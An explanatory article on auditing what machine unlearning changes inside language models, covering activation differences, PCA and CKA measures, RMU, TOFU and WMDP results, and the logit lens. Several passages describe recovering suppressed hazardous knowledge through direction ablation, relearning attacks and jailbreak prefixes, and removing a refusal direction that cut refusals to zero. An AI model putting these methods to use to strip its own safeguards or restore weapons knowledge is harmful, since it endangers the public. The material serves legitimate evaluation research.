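# Auditing What Unlearning Changed Inside a Language Model: Activation Tracking, Sparse Features and Logit Analysis

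## What unlearning is, and why its results are checked inside the model

Machine unlearning means removing chosen knowledge from a trained model without retraining it from scratch. A large language model learns from a huge body of text to predict the next word, and the unwanted knowledge it picks up might be a person's private details, a copyrighted book or information that would help someone build a weapon. The most straightforward solution would be to delete the text containing that knowledge and retrain the model, but Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, call this impractical given the size of the training data. Unlearning methods therefore alter the finished model, usually with a short round of extra training.

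An unlearning method should remove the text or facts in the forget set from a model and leave those in the retain set intact. *SoK* (Ren, Xing and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the field, describes the task with three models. The original model was trained on all the data, including the forget set. The unlearned model is the original after an unlearning method has been applied. The retain model was trained the same way as the original but without the forget set, and it serves as the standard. If $p_u$ and $p^*$ are the output distributions of the unlearned model and the retain model, the task is to minimise $D(p_u, p^*)$, where $D$ is a measure of the distance between two distributions.

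Both distributions describe outputs. Two models could give the same answer to every test question and still store different information, so researchers also compare the insides of models.

### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits its input into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and converts each token into a long vector of numbers. That vector is the start of the residual stream, a running vector at each token that every layer reads from and adds to. If $h^{(l)}$ is the residual stream after layer $l$, then

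$$h^{(l)} = h^{(l-1)} + a^{(l)} + m^{(l)},$$

where $a^{(l)}$ comes from the layer's attention and $m^{(l)}$ from its MLP (multilayer perceptron).

Attention moves information between tokens. Ren and colleagues use the example "The author of Watermelon on the Moon was born in 1988". Predicting the year requires the title, which appears several tokens earlier, and attention carries it forward. The MLP works on each token separately and is made up of many neurons. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes how each neuron computes one number, its activation, and adds that number times a fixed vector to the residual stream. After the last layer, an output matrix turns the residual stream into one score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. A standard function then converts the logits into probabilities for the next token.

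Training sets a model's weights, such as the output matrix and the neurons' fixed vectors, and they stay the same from one prompt to the next. Activations, in the general sense, are all the numbers the model computes at a given layer and token while processing text, so they change with the prompt. A fact can be stored in the weights without leaving a readable trace in the activations for a particular prompt, so an audit that relies on activations can miss it.

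### What the methods do to a model

*LLM Unlearning Under the Microscope* (2025) sorts twelve recent methods into three families. Some drive the model's outputs away from the forget set, some train it to reject questions about the forget set, and some disturb its internal representations.

Gradient ascent is the oldest and simplest way to drive outputs away. Ordinary training adjusts the weights to make the training text more probable, and gradient ascent runs this backwards on the forget set $D_f$ by minimising

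$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{GA}} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_f}\left[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\right],$$

where $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that a model with weights $\theta$ gives to answer $y$ after prompt $x$. A log-probability has no lower limit, so the loss can always fall further, and the damage easily spreads to abilities nobody meant to touch. Developers therefore usually add a second term that trains on the retain set in the normal direction (a combination called gradient difference) or one that keeps predictions on the retain set close to the original model's.

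Negative preference optimisation (NPO) puts a brake on the same push. Write $r$ for the probability that the model being trained gives to the forget-set answer, divided by the probability that the original model gave to it. The NPO loss is then

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{NPO}} = \frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{D_f}\left[\log\left(1 + r^\beta\right)\right],$$

with $\beta$ a positive constant. Differentiating the loss gives the gradient-ascent push on each example, multiplied by $2r^\beta/(1+r^\beta)$. At the start $r$ is 1 and so is the multiplier, which means NPO begins exactly as gradient ascent does. As the answer becomes less probable than it was in the original model, $r$ falls towards zero and the push fades out.

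Neither loss specifies what the model should produce in place of the forgotten answer, and gradient ascent in particular often leaves it producing nonsense. In "I don't know" training, developers specify a replacement by pairing forget-set questions with a fixed refusal and training the model to prefer it. A variant uses plausible wrong answers instead. This training does not act directly on the stored fact, and the model can succeed by learning only which questions call for a refusal.

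Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) works on hidden states, the activations in the middle of the network. Developers choose a layer $l$, draw one random unit vector $u$, and train a few consecutive layers to minimise

$$\mathbb{E}_{x_f \in D_f}\left\|h_\theta^{(l)}(x_f) - c\,u\right\|^2 + \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{x_r \in D_r}\left\|h_\theta^{(l)}(x_r) - h_{\text{ref}}^{(l)}(x_r)\right\|^2 .$$

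The left term pushes the hidden states of forget-set text towards the random target $c\,u$, so that later layers receive noise instead of content. The right term keeps the hidden states of the retain set $D_r$ close to those in the original model, and $\alpha$ sets the balance between the two. Hidden states grow longer in deeper layers, and Ren and colleagues report that RMU fails to converge there when the target's length $c$ is too small.

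Other systems leave the weights alone and change the prompt, for instance by inserting examples with wrong answers. Auditing the weights reveals no changes in those cases, because the original model is intact.

### TOFU and WMDP

Two benchmarks recur throughout this field. One is TOFU (Task of Fictitious Unlearning), which contains 20 question-and-answer pairs about each of 200 invented authors, 4,000 in all. Models don't learn about these authors in ordinary training, so researchers first fine-tune (further train) a model on all the pairs. They then try to make it unlearn 2, 10 or 20 of the authors (1%, 5% or 10%). To measure side effects, they ask questions about real authors and general world facts. Training a retain model takes little compute because researchers just fine-tune the same starting model on the remaining authors.

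Testing unlearning on knowledge from a late fine-tuning stage is less realistic than testing it on knowledge from pretraining, the phase in which a model learns most of what it knows. Deeb and Roger found signs that the fine-tuning tests overestimate how robust unlearning is compared with the pretraining tests. Ren and colleagues add that a model fine-tuned on a small synthetic dataset tends to lose the new material during any further training, so some of the apparent unlearning may be ordinary forgetting.

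WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy) tests hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity with multiple-choice questions. Models learn this knowledge in pretraining, so WMDP doesn't require fine-tuning them on it first and is closer to how safety researchers intend to use unlearning. However, a true retain model, which auditors would use as the standard for comparison, would require pretraining again on filtered data. Audits on WMDP therefore mostly compare only the original and unlearned models.

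### Removal and suppression

Unlearning can remove knowledge from a model or suppress it, leaving it in the model but keeping it out of the output. Ren and colleagues base their survey on this distinction and classify methods by which effect they are meant to have. Gradient ascent and NPO are meant to remove knowledge, while "I don't know" training and RMU are meant to suppress it.

Ren and colleagues conclude that the result of gradient ascent differs from its intention, which is to remove knowledge from the model. Its loss rewards the model for making errors whenever forget-set text appears in the prompt. A model can satisfy that loss either by losing the fact or by detecting the topic and behaving as if it had lost the fact. One behavioural finding suggests detection. When researchers placed a forget-set question next to an ordinary one, unlearned models failed on the ordinary question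 too, so something in the forget-set question seems to trigger the failure. Ren and colleagues know of no theory that guarantees removal in a language model, and of no conclusive experimental method to verify it.

Deeb and Roger supply an exact definition of what such a method would have to verify. Take a question whose answer nobody could guess from general knowledge, such as whether the World Health Organization dates from 1948 or 1949. Let $Y$ be the answer that the training data happened to contain, $\theta$ the weights after training and $U$ the unlearning process. Removal is complete if and only if

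$$I(U(\theta), Y) = 0,$$

where $I$ is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. Had the organisation's founding year been different, in other words, the weights after unlearning would show no predictable difference. Suppression fails this standard however well the model behaves. The quantity is out of reach for a real model, since it concerns all the ways training could have gone, and every practical test is a stand-in for it.

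Ren and colleagues suggest that complying with privacy laws may demand strong guarantees of removal, whereas filtering harmful knowledge may only require suppression. Article 17 of the General Data Protection Regulation, the European Union's privacy law, entitles people to have their personal data deleted, for example after they withdraw consent. In *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, Barez, Fu and colleagues (2025) point out that the law treats deletion as something that either happened or did not, but existing verification techniques give only probabilities.

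Suppressing harmful knowledge may be enough for a model that people can reach only through a company's own interface, with other safeguards around it. It is not enough once the developer publishes the weights or sells access to fine-tuning, because outsiders can then train the model further. Barez and colleagues warn that a small amount of fine-tuning, even on unrelated and benign data, can bring hazardous knowledge back. For open-weight models, removing hazardous knowledge is therefore at least as necessary as removing private data.

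### Why tests of answers fall short

The usual way to check unlearning is to ask the model about the forget set and score its answers. *Can LLMs Truly Forget?* (Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers at the University of Massachusetts Amherst and Microsoft, shows how much this can miss. Microsoft Research presented the study in a blog post, *Forgotten, or just hidden?*, in November 2026. The researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small open-weight model, on all 200 TOFU authors and then applied six unlearning methods to it.

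Each result's score, called forget quality, compares the unlearned model's behaviour on the forget set with that of a retain model. TOFU defines the score as the p-value of a statistical test for a difference between the two. A forget quality of 0.999 therefore means the test detected practically no difference, not that 99.9% of the knowledge is gone. With only 40 questions, as in the smallest TOFU split, the test can easily miss a real difference. Two of the six methods relied on the prompt alone, and their scores fell below 0.01 when the forget set grew to 20 authors.

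The other four changed the weights: NPO, RMU, a simplified NPO called SimNPO, and AltPO, which penalises the forgotten answer and rewards a plausible alternative. In a second test of these methods, Gupta and colleagues rewrote the 40 questions about two forgotten authors in eight styles and counted how often the response revealed forget-set information.

| Method | Forget quality, plain questions | Leakage, changed questions |
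|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | – | 87.5% |
| NPO | 0.919 | 72.8% |
| SimNPO | 0.999 | 74.7% |
| AltPO | 0.919 | 75.3% |
| RMU | 0.765 | 84.3% |

The SimNPO model was almost indistinguishable on the standard score from a model never trained on the two authors. But when the questions were changed, it leaked information about them roughly three-quarters of the time, only 13 percentage points less often than without unlearning.

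The exact percentages are somewhat uncertain. A second language model scored leakage from 0 to 1, and any score above 0.2 counted as a leak. A human annotator checked ten of the 1,280 responses and agreed with the judge model on seven. In two of the other three, the judge model had counted a false answer as a leak. Its scores correlated strongly (0.924) with word overlap between the response and the true answer, but this is limited reassurance because a wrong answer can repeat most of the right one's wording. Gupta and colleagues also compared their leakage rates with those of the model before unlearning, not with those of a retain model, so it is hard to say how many leaks lucky guesses would produce. One question, for example, asks only for an author's gender, which is easy to guess. The results also cover only one small model and two invented people.

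Still, luck cannot explain everything, since one response reproduced, word for word, a long sentence about how the professions of an invented novelist's parents had shaped the novelist's style. Some changes of wording also worked better than others. Plain translations of the questions into seven other languages produced leaks in just 2.95% of cases, though by a different measure, so an auditor who had tried only the translations would have passed all four models.

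Asking more questions does not fully solve the problem. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2025) found that a fact that looks erased can be inferred from related facts left in the model, even if the model holds those with low confidence. Ren and colleagues note that a model may fail to produce the forgotten answer while still giving it a high probability. Some stronger attacks have the opposite problem, because they optimise the input so heavily that they can make a model output facts it never learned. An auditor would then find knowledge that the attack had put there. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (2025) proposes that future tests should inject as little information as possible.

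Deeb and Roger avoided that problem in 2024 by using facts that are independent of one another, such as the years of major twentieth-century events. They had the model unlearn all the facts, then split them into five parts, retrained the model on four (628 facts) and tested it on the fifth (157 facts). Learning the date of one event does not help the model guess the date of another, so any accuracy recovered on the 157 must come from what the weights still held. They tested gradient difference, RMU and training on wrong answers, mainly on Llama 3 8B, and set the strength of each method so that accuracy on the retain set fell by no more than 5%. For knowledge from pretraining, retraining restored at least 88% of the model's accuracy before unlearning.

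This was strong evidence that the leading methods of the time suppressed knowledge more than they removed it. It did not show where in the network the knowledge was stored or what was blocking it. Even if retraining had failed to recover the knowledge, that would not have shown it was gone, since knowledge can survive in a form that this kind of retraining does not recover.

### The three questions of an internal audit

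In January 2025 Barez and colleagues named two promising additions to such tests. One is tracking how a model's activations change. The other is using interpretability tools, which help researchers make sense of a network's internal numbers, to see how unlearning affects the features the model has learned. They called making these methods practical and light enough on compute an open challenge. Later that year, Ren and colleagues similarly wrote that true removal will likely require advances in interpretability. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense*, a survey from July 2026, still lists the direct inspection of representations as an open problem and finds no standard framework that reliably distinguishes suppression from genuine forgetting.

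Interpretability tools have multiplied. Shone and Dunlap (2026) write in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* that most of these tools work on directions in the residual stream or on features that a separate network learns from activations, and few work on individual neurons. Their neuron-level comparison suggests that most of the unlearning methods they tested hide hazardous knowledge rather than remove it.

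An auditor looking inside the model has three questions to answer, whatever the tool. The first is what changed. To find out, the auditor runs the same text through the original and the unlearned model and looks for the layers, neurons or features that differ. These differences can show whether a method altered the place where a fact is stored or only the route from there to the output.

Another question is what forget-set knowledge remains. A retain model is worth training to answer it, because some of what an auditor can read from an unlearned model might also be readable from any competent model, including one that never saw the forget set. Failing to find the knowledge is weak evidence that it is gone. Deeb and Roger point out that probes, small classifiers trained to read facts from activations, do poorly on RMU models even though other attacks still recover the knowledge from them.

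The auditor then repeats the comparison on the retain set and on unrelated text to find out what else the method damaged. RMU's loss, for instance, keeps hidden states close to their original values only on the retain text its developers supplied, so the auditor has to check other text for changes.

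## Comparing activations before and after unlearning

The most direct way to find out what unlearning changed is to subtract the original model's activations from the unlearned model's, layer by layer. This takes only one pass through each model per prompt and no extra training, but it requires a copy of the original model, which an outside auditor may not have. *Probe-Geometry Alignment* (Rupa and Andy, 2026) presents an audit that works without one.

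### Recording and subtracting

The auditor starts with two collections of prompts, one about the forget set and one about the retain set. Both models have to process exactly the same text. If each model wrote its own answer, the answers would soon diverge and the tokens would no longer match up. For every prompt $x$, layer $l$ and token position $j$, the auditor records the residual stream in the original model, $h_o$, and in the unlearned model, $h_u$, and computes

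$$\delta_j^{(l)}(x) = h_{u,j}^{(l)}(x) - h_{o,j}^{(l)}(x).$$

A model with 32 layers and a residual stream of 4,096 numbers produces about 13 million such differences for one prompt of 100 tokens, so the auditor has to summarise them. The usual summary fixes a token position, often the last token of the prompt, where the model is about to begin its answer, and averages over all the prompts in a set $D$:

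$$\Delta^{(l)}(D) = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x \in D}\delta^{(l)}(x).$$

The length (norm) of this mean difference vector, $\|\Delta\|$, is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Suppose the residual stream had only three numbers, and the mean shift was $(4, 0, 3)$ on forget prompts and $(0.3, 0, 0.4)$ on retain prompts. The lengths are $\sqrt{16+9} = 5$ and $\sqrt{0.09+0.16} = 0.5$, so the change is ten times larger on the forget prompts, where it was intended.

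Cosine similarity compares directions and leaves out length:

$$\cos(a, b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\|a\|\,\|b\|}.$$

Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones. Auditors mostly use it to compare a prompt's activations in the two models, where a low value means that unlearning changed the activation's direction. They can also use it to compare two shifts in activations. In the example it is $2.4/(5 \times 0.5) = 0.96$, so the retain prompts' activations moved in almost the same direction as the forget prompts' activations, but less far. That could happen if whatever disturbs activations on forget-set text also has a weak effect on other text.

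None of these numbers measures knowledge. Suppose that in the original model, prompts whose answer is 1948 produce the activation $(1, 2, 0)$ and prompts whose answer is 1949 produce $(1, -2, 0)$, so the middle number encodes the year. If unlearning adds $(4, 0, 3)$ to both, they become $(5, 2, 3)$ and $(5, -2, 3)$. The mean shift has length 5, but the middle number still separates the two years, although the later layers may produce nonsense from such unfamiliar input. If unlearning instead turns both activations into $(1, 0, 0)$, the shifts are $(0, -2, 0)$ and $(0, 2, 0)$. These average to zero, even though this layer no longer distinguishes the years.

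Averaging the lengths of the individual shifts, instead of taking the length of their average, would have detected the second case. The two calculations also give different results in real models. *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) compared a fine-tuned model with its unlearned version and found that the average distance between matching activations was small in the early and middle layers and grew sharply near the output. However, the distance between the two models' mean activations stayed roughly constant across layers for most languages. This suggests that the changes near the output point in different directions for different prompts and partly cancel out in the average. Unlearning also did not return the model to its state before fine-tuning, since the unlearned model was about as far from that state as the fine-tuned model was.

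### Principal components, CKA and Fisher information

Some measures describe how a whole set of activations is arranged. *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (Xu, Yue and colleagues, 2025) combines several of them to study when forgetting can be undone.

Two come from principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which a set of activations varies most. Let $c_1$ and $c_2$ be the top two directions for the original model at some layer. PCA similarity is the cosine between $c_1$ and the top direction in the unlearned model, so a value near 1 means that the main axis of variation has not turned. PCA shift is the movement of the average activation along $c_1$ and $c_2$. Xu and colleagues average its size over all $L$ layers to get the mean PCA distance, which can be written in terms of the mean difference vector:

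$$d_{\text{PCA}} = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L}\sqrt{\left(\Delta^{(l)}\cdot c_1^{(l)}\right)^2 + \left(\Delta^{(l)}\cdot c_2^{(l)}\right)^2}.$$

In other words, it is the length of the part of the mean shift that lies in a two-dimensional plane. If $c_1$ and $c_2$ were the first two axes of the toy example, the shift $(4, 0, 3)$ would score 4, and a shift of $(0, 0, 3)$ would score 0. The part outside the plane may matter. Researchers studying relearning attacks, in which someone trains an unlearned model further to bring the knowledge back, found that the attacks easily reverse changes along the dominant directions of the activations, while changes along minor directions are harder to reverse.

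Centred kernel alignment (CKA) compares representational geometry, meaning which prompts a model represents as alike and which as different. Let $X$ and $Y$ be matrices with one row per prompt, holding the activations of the original and the unlearned model at one layer, and subtract each matrix's average row from all its rows. With $K_X = XX^\top$ and $K_Y = YY^\top$,

$$\text{CKA}(X, Y) = \frac{\text{Tr}(K_X K_Y)}{\sqrt{\text{Tr}(K_X^2)\,\text{Tr}(K_Y^2)}}.$$

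Each entry of $K_X$ is the inner product of two prompts' activations, so CKA is close to 1 when the two models relate the prompts to one another in the same pattern, and near 0 when the patterns do not overlap. Because the average is subtracted, shifting every prompt's activations by the same amount does not change CKA. If unlearning moved every forget prompt by exactly $(4, 0, 3)$, CKA on those prompts would still be 1. It therefore makes sense to report both CKA and the size of the shift.

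Fisher information adds a measure of how sensitive the model's predictions are to a small change in each weight. It is the average squared gradient of the model's log-probabilities with respect to that weight.

### The disruptive direction in RMU

RMU is a natural test for activation tracking because it acts directly on hidden states. In 2024, researchers ran hazardous biology and cybersecurity prompts through Zephyr-7B-beta and its RMU version and compared the residual streams at the last token. The activations began to differ sharply at the input to layer 8, the point that RMU training had targeted. The norm of the RMU model's activations also rose suddenly there.

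The researchers then tested what the shift was doing. They took the mean difference between the two models, scaled it to a unit vector $\hat{u}$ and removed that direction from the RMU model's activations as it ran:

$$h' = h - (h \cdot \hat{u})\,\hat{u}.$$

They removed one biology direction and one cybersecurity direction at the same time. The RMU model had been answering hazardous questions with gibberish, and the removal mostly made it coherent again. It also closed about 71% of the gap between the RMU model and the original on WMDP's biology questions, and about 45% on its cybersecurity questions. So a large part of RMU's effect comes from adding a large junk vector to the residual stream in hazardous contexts. This fits the theoretical result in Dang, Pham and colleagues' *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning* that steering hidden states in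 this way lowers the model's confidence in the tokens it produces.

The rest of the gap is harder to explain. When prompted for a mutation that makes influenza resistant to a particular drug, the original model gave one, the RMU model produced almost nothing but line breaks, and the repaired model produced a fluent sentence stating that no such mutation was known. RMU may have damaged some knowledge as well as suppressing it. One guess is that neurons that used to contribute to correct answers now write junk, so removing the junk does not restore their original contributions. Preliminary tests of this idea were inconclusive.

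In 2026 another researcher repeated the experiment on six unlearned versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, all trained to forget WMDP's biology material. The original model answers 73.2% of WMDP's biology questions correctly, and guessing among the four options gives 25%. As a separate test of what biology knowledge remained, the researcher fine-tuned each version on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems that could not have taught it any biology.

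| Unlearning method | Accuracy after unlearning | Best accuracy after removing a direction | Share of gap recovered | Accuracy after mathematics fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 28.0% | 53.9% | 57% | 69.5% |
| RMU with ILU | 34.3% | 57.9% | 61% | 57.8% |
| NPO | 26.6% | 56.4% | 64% | 49.3% |
| "I don't know" training (IDK-AP) | 34.9% | 42.1% | 19% | 40.4% |
| Gradient difference | 26.4% | no confirmed recovery | – | 54.1% |
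| NPO with ILU | 27.2% | no confirmed recovery | – | 44.3% |

ILU is a training addition meant to make unlearning survive later fine-tuning. Removing random directions, or a matched control direction, produced no significant recovery, and scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, stayed flat. The recovery in the first four rows was therefore specific to the direction in which unlearning had moved the activations. However, the figures somewhat overstate the recovery because they are the best results found. The researcher tried 16 combinations of layer and averaging method for each of the four methods other than the two RMU variants.

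Multiple-choice accuracy also exaggerates how much knowledge came back. The NPO model wrote incoherent text whatever the prompt, so its 64% is hard to interpret. For the two RMU versions, the researcher read the explanations the models wrote on questions where removing the direction had changed the answer. Only 40% (RMU) and 47% (RMU with ILU) of these explanations supported the correct choice, and many of the others contradicted it. Contradictions were almost as common on questions the models had answered correctly all along. Much of this incoherence was therefore a general fault of the unlearned models.

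The two failures don't show that the knowledge was gone, because removing a direction can only work if a single direction blocks access to it. Even for RMU, where this worked well, fine-tuning on mathematics recovered much more. The fine-tuning results for the two failed cases are also unclear. The gradient-difference model gained 28 points on WMDP but also 30 on MMLU, so it may only have been recovering from general damage, and the model trained with NPO and ILU still wrote incoherent text.

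Removing a different direction gave a clearer negative result. In the version trained with RMU and ILU, the researcher found a direction that controlled refusals, and removing it cut the refusal rate on harmful prompts from 98% to 0%. Accuracy on the biology questions did not improve, and the confidence interval ruled out a gain of more than 1.4 percentage points, so the ordinary refusal mechanism was not keeping this model from answering.

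### Reversible and irreversible forgetting

Xu and colleagues asked whether the size of a shift predicts how easily forgotten material comes back. They worked mainly with Yi-6B and Qwen2.5-7B. For Yi-6B, the forget set was scientific paper abstracts and GitHub code. They applied one to 100 successive unlearning requests, then briefly fine-tuned the model on no more text than the forget set contained. They call forgetting reversible if this relearning nearly restores accuracy on the forget set, and catastrophic if unlearning also ruins accuracy on the retain set.

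After a single request, PCA similarity and CKA stayed close to 1 in every layer, and relearning brought accuracy on the forget set back to about 77% for several methods, against 78.9% in the original model. The results of 100 requests depended heavily on the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights. These are the figures for gradient ascent on Yi-6B, with the run at $6 \times 10^{-6}$ taken from a separate experiment:

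| Learning rate | Forget accuracy after unlearning | Mean PCA distance | Forget accuracy after relearning | Mean PCA distance after relearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $3 \times 10^{-6}$ | 16.8% | 9.6 | 80.8% | 2.1 |
| $5 \times 10^{-6}$ | 9.1% | 11.5 | 80.0% | 1.4 |
| $6 \times 10^{-6}$ | 0.0% | 31.7 | 78.2% | 1.0 |
| $3 \times 10^{-5}$ | 0.05% | 133.2 | 2.1% | 104.6 |

At the two highest learning rates, both models scored almost zero on the forget set, so testing their answers could not have distinguished them. During relearning, one model regained almost all of its lost performance, while the other regained almost none. Their mean PCA distances already differed before relearning, which is the best evidence that activation tracking adds information to behavioural tests. But the distance at the highest rate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 60 to 206 across four random seeds.

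In the irreversible case, relearning failed because the network was badly damaged, so this case is not an example of successful unlearning. Accuracy on the retain set had also fallen to zero, activations on retain-set text had moved almost as far (121.5), and the model scored 19.3% on a five-option common-sense test, about what guessing would give.

In the run at $6 \times 10^{-6}$, recovery also depended heavily on the method. Xu and colleagues tried rephrased prompts, a jailbreak prefix (text meant to get around a model's safeguards), five worked examples from the forget set, and quantisation, which stores the weights with less precision. None raised accuracy above 0.03%. But fine-tuning on a tenth of the forget set raised it to 67.3%, and on a full-sized set of unrelated text to 65.7%. Only a comparison with a retain model could show how much of the recovery from unrelated text is general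 skill at predicting abstracts and code.

No fixed distance separates reversible from irreversible forgetting. Qwen3-14B moved by a mean PCA distance of 40.4 under gradient ascent and still recovered to 77.0%. Llama-3-8B-Instruct moved by 1.26 under an aggressive run of NPO and recovered to 43.6%, but under gradient ascent it moved twice as far (2.56) and recovered to 77.2%. Distances also vary with the text, and were much smaller for TOFU than for the abstracts and code, which Xu and colleagues attribute to TOFU's short and less varied entries. An auditor can use the mean PCA distance to compare runs of one method on one model and dataset, but values from different settings are hardly comparable.

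Xu and colleagues also looked for forgetting that was permanent without being catastrophic. They came closest by combining gradient difference with WAGLE, which updates only the most influential weights. After 50 requests, Yi-6B scored 27.8% on the forget set, and fine-tuning on unrelated text raised this only to 31.5%. The activations had moved 26.0 on forget-set text and 8.4 on retain-set text, so the change was fairly well targeted. But accuracy on the retain set fell by a considerable 14 points. The relearning test was also weak, because it used none of the forget set, and in the main experiments fine-tuning on a tenth of it had been enough to restore performance. Xu and colleagues accordingly call the result only "seemingly irreversible".

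They also explain why a small shift can go with a large change in behaviour. If unlearning changes the weights $\theta$ by a small amount $\epsilon$, then to a first approximation

$$\log p(y \mid x; \theta + \epsilon) \approx \log p(y \mid x; \theta) + \nabla_\theta \log p(y \mid x; \theta)^\top \epsilon.$$

The second term can be large even when $\epsilon$ is small, particularly if the change is in the last layers, where it acts on the logits directly. Accuracy then collapses while activations in the earlier layers barely change. *An Illusion of Unlearning?* similarly found that many leading unlearning methods appeared to work mainly because the last-layer features no longer lined up with the classifier.

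### Distance from a retain model

The distance between the original and unlearned models' activations shows how far unlearning moved them, but not whether it moved them towards those of a retain model. If a retain model exists, the auditor can check this by measuring how similar its activations are to those of the audited model before and after unlearning. Most of the evidence on this comparison comes from models much smaller than large language models.

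Unlearning often fails to bring a model's activations closer to those of a retrained model. *RULER* (2026) measured the change in cosine similarity between the two on ten datasets, including heart-disease and credit records, and found that activations for forget-set records mostly moved away from the retrained model's. *Benchmarking Unlearning for Vision Transformers* (2026) used CKA on image models and found that an unlearned model is not necessarily more similar to the retrained one than the original was.

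The results depend heavily on the choice of layer. *Erased, but Not Gone* (2026) reports that in the first three of the four layers it examined, even the original model, which had unlearned nothing, had a CKA of about 0.9 with the retrained model. Only the layer just before the classifier clearly separated the methods. Any similarity to a retrained model therefore needs to be compared with the original model's score, or an auditor could mistake 0.9 for a sign of success.

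It is less clear whether a large distance from the retain model is a fault. *Benchmarking Unlearning for Vision Transformers* concludes that successful unlearning doesn't have to reproduce the retrained model's internal representations. But the distance can matter later. In *Do unlearning algorithms learn the right features?* (2026), the method that came closest to retraining in accuracy had the largest feature mismatch on the forget set. It also had one of the largest accuracy gaps from retraining after the models had partly relearned the forget set.

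### Traces on unrelated text

In *Unlearning Isn't Invisible*, Chen, Pal and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers to tell original models from unlearned ones by their written answers or by their final activations before the logits. The classifiers could detect unlearning with over 90% accuracy even on prompts unrelated to the forget set, and unlearning was easier to detect in larger models.

To find the source of these traces, Chen and colleagues projected the activations of Yi-34B onto their main directions of variation. The shift was visible in the final layer for NPO but in an MLP at layer 13 for RMU, so an audit limited to the last layer may miss RMU's effect. Detecting a trace reveals that a model has undergone unlearning, which Chen and colleagues consider a risk in itself because it could help an attacker work out what the model was meant to forget. The trace does not measure how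 much of that knowledge remains.

The average activation difference on unrelated text can also reveal what a model was trained on. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, studied 33 models fine-tuned on narrow material, such as false facts about baking or risky financial advice. They ran each model and the version from before fine-tuning on 10,000 samples of ordinary text, then averaged the differences in middle-layer activations at each of the first five token positions. When they translated the baking model's average differences into words, they got terms such as "culinary". Adding these differences, scaled up, to the model's activations made it write text resembling its training data.

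An AI agent that received these results and could send five prompts to the models identified the broad purpose of the training in 91% of cases. An agent without the results did so in only 39% of cases, even with 50 prompts.

Unlearning is usually a short fine-tuning run on narrow material too, so the same technique might reveal the topic of a forget set to an auditor who doesn't know it. However, Minder and colleagues did not test unlearned models, and the trace could be weaker in them. When they mixed unrelated text into the training data, the trace mostly disappeared, and when there was as much unrelated text as narrow material, the agents no longer reliably recognised the topic. Many unlearning methods also train on a retain set, which could have the same effect.

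The most informative token position varied from model to model, and later positions were generally less informative. Averaging over every token in a long document would dilute a signal concentrated in the first few tokens, so it is safer to average over prompts at each position separately and combine positions only after checking that they agree.

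## Reading what the middle layers still contain

An auditor can use the logit lens or a probe to test directly whether a model's activations still contain the forgotten answer. Measuring how far unlearning moved the activations does not show this. The logit lens uses the model's own output matrix to turn a middle layer's activation into word predictions, but it tends to miss knowledge that is present. A probe is a classifier that the auditor has to train, and it can appear to find knowledge that the model never had.

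### How the logit lens works

Because every layer adds to the same residual stream, an auditor can apply the output matrix after any layer, not just the last. This gives the prediction the model would make if the remaining layers added nothing. *What do your logits know?* (2026) credits the idea to nostalgebraist, a pseudonymous researcher who published it in 2020.

The auditor takes the residual stream $h^{(l)}$ after layer $l$, usually at the last token of a question, and computes

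$$p^{(l)} = \text{softmax}\left(W_{\text{out}}\,\text{LN}(h^{(l)})\right).$$

LN, the normalisation the model applies before its output matrix $W_{\text{out}}$, rescales the vector to a standard size. Multiplying the result by $W_{\text{out}}$ gives the logits. Softmax turns each logit $z_i$ into a probability, $e^{z_i}/\sum_j e^{z_j}$, so in a vocabulary of three words the logits 3, 1 and 0 become 84%, 11% and 4%. The auditor then looks up the probability of the forgotten answer and repeats the calculation for every layer of both models.

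Suppose the forget set contains the fact that an invented author was born in Lisbon. The logit lens might give these (also invented) probabilities for "Lisbon" in four models with 32 layers:

| After layer | Original model | Unlearned model A | Unlearned model B | Retain model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 16 | 6% | 6% | 1% | 1% |
| 20 | 35% | 33% | 2% | 2% |
| 24 | 68% | 61% | 2% | 3% |
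| 28 | 85% | 14% | 1% | 3% |
| 32 (output) | 93% | 0% | 0% | 3% |

Models A and B give the same output, so testing their answers can't distinguish them. In model A, "Lisbon" becomes more probable through the middle layers almost exactly as in the original model, then disappears after layer 24. This suggests that the model still retrieves the city and the last layers suppress it, so the auditor can examine those layers next. In model B, "Lisbon" is never more probable than in the retain model, which was not trained on data about the author and gives the city a few per cent only because it is a plausible birthplace.

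Model B's column shows what removal would look like, but the logit lens can also miss knowledge that is still present. The lens detects a direction in the residual stream only if the output matrix turns it into different scores for different words. In the three-number example from the previous section, the middle number encoded the year. If the output matrix ignored that number, the lens would miss the year, even though a later layer could still recover it. *PatchLens* (2026) similarly warns that information a model relies on later may never appear among the top-ranked words. In at least one case, the logit lens indicates erasure but swapping activations between models does not.

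Readings from early layers are the least reliable, because the model isn't trained to apply the output matrix directly to those layers. *The Latin Substrate* (2026), a study of how models choose between writing systems, restricted its logit-lens analysis to the last ten layers for this reason. The tuned lens refines this method by learning a correction for each layer before applying the output matrix, which gives better-calibrated predictions for middle layers. But the plain logit lens requires no training by the auditor, so the knowledge it finds cannot have come from the test.

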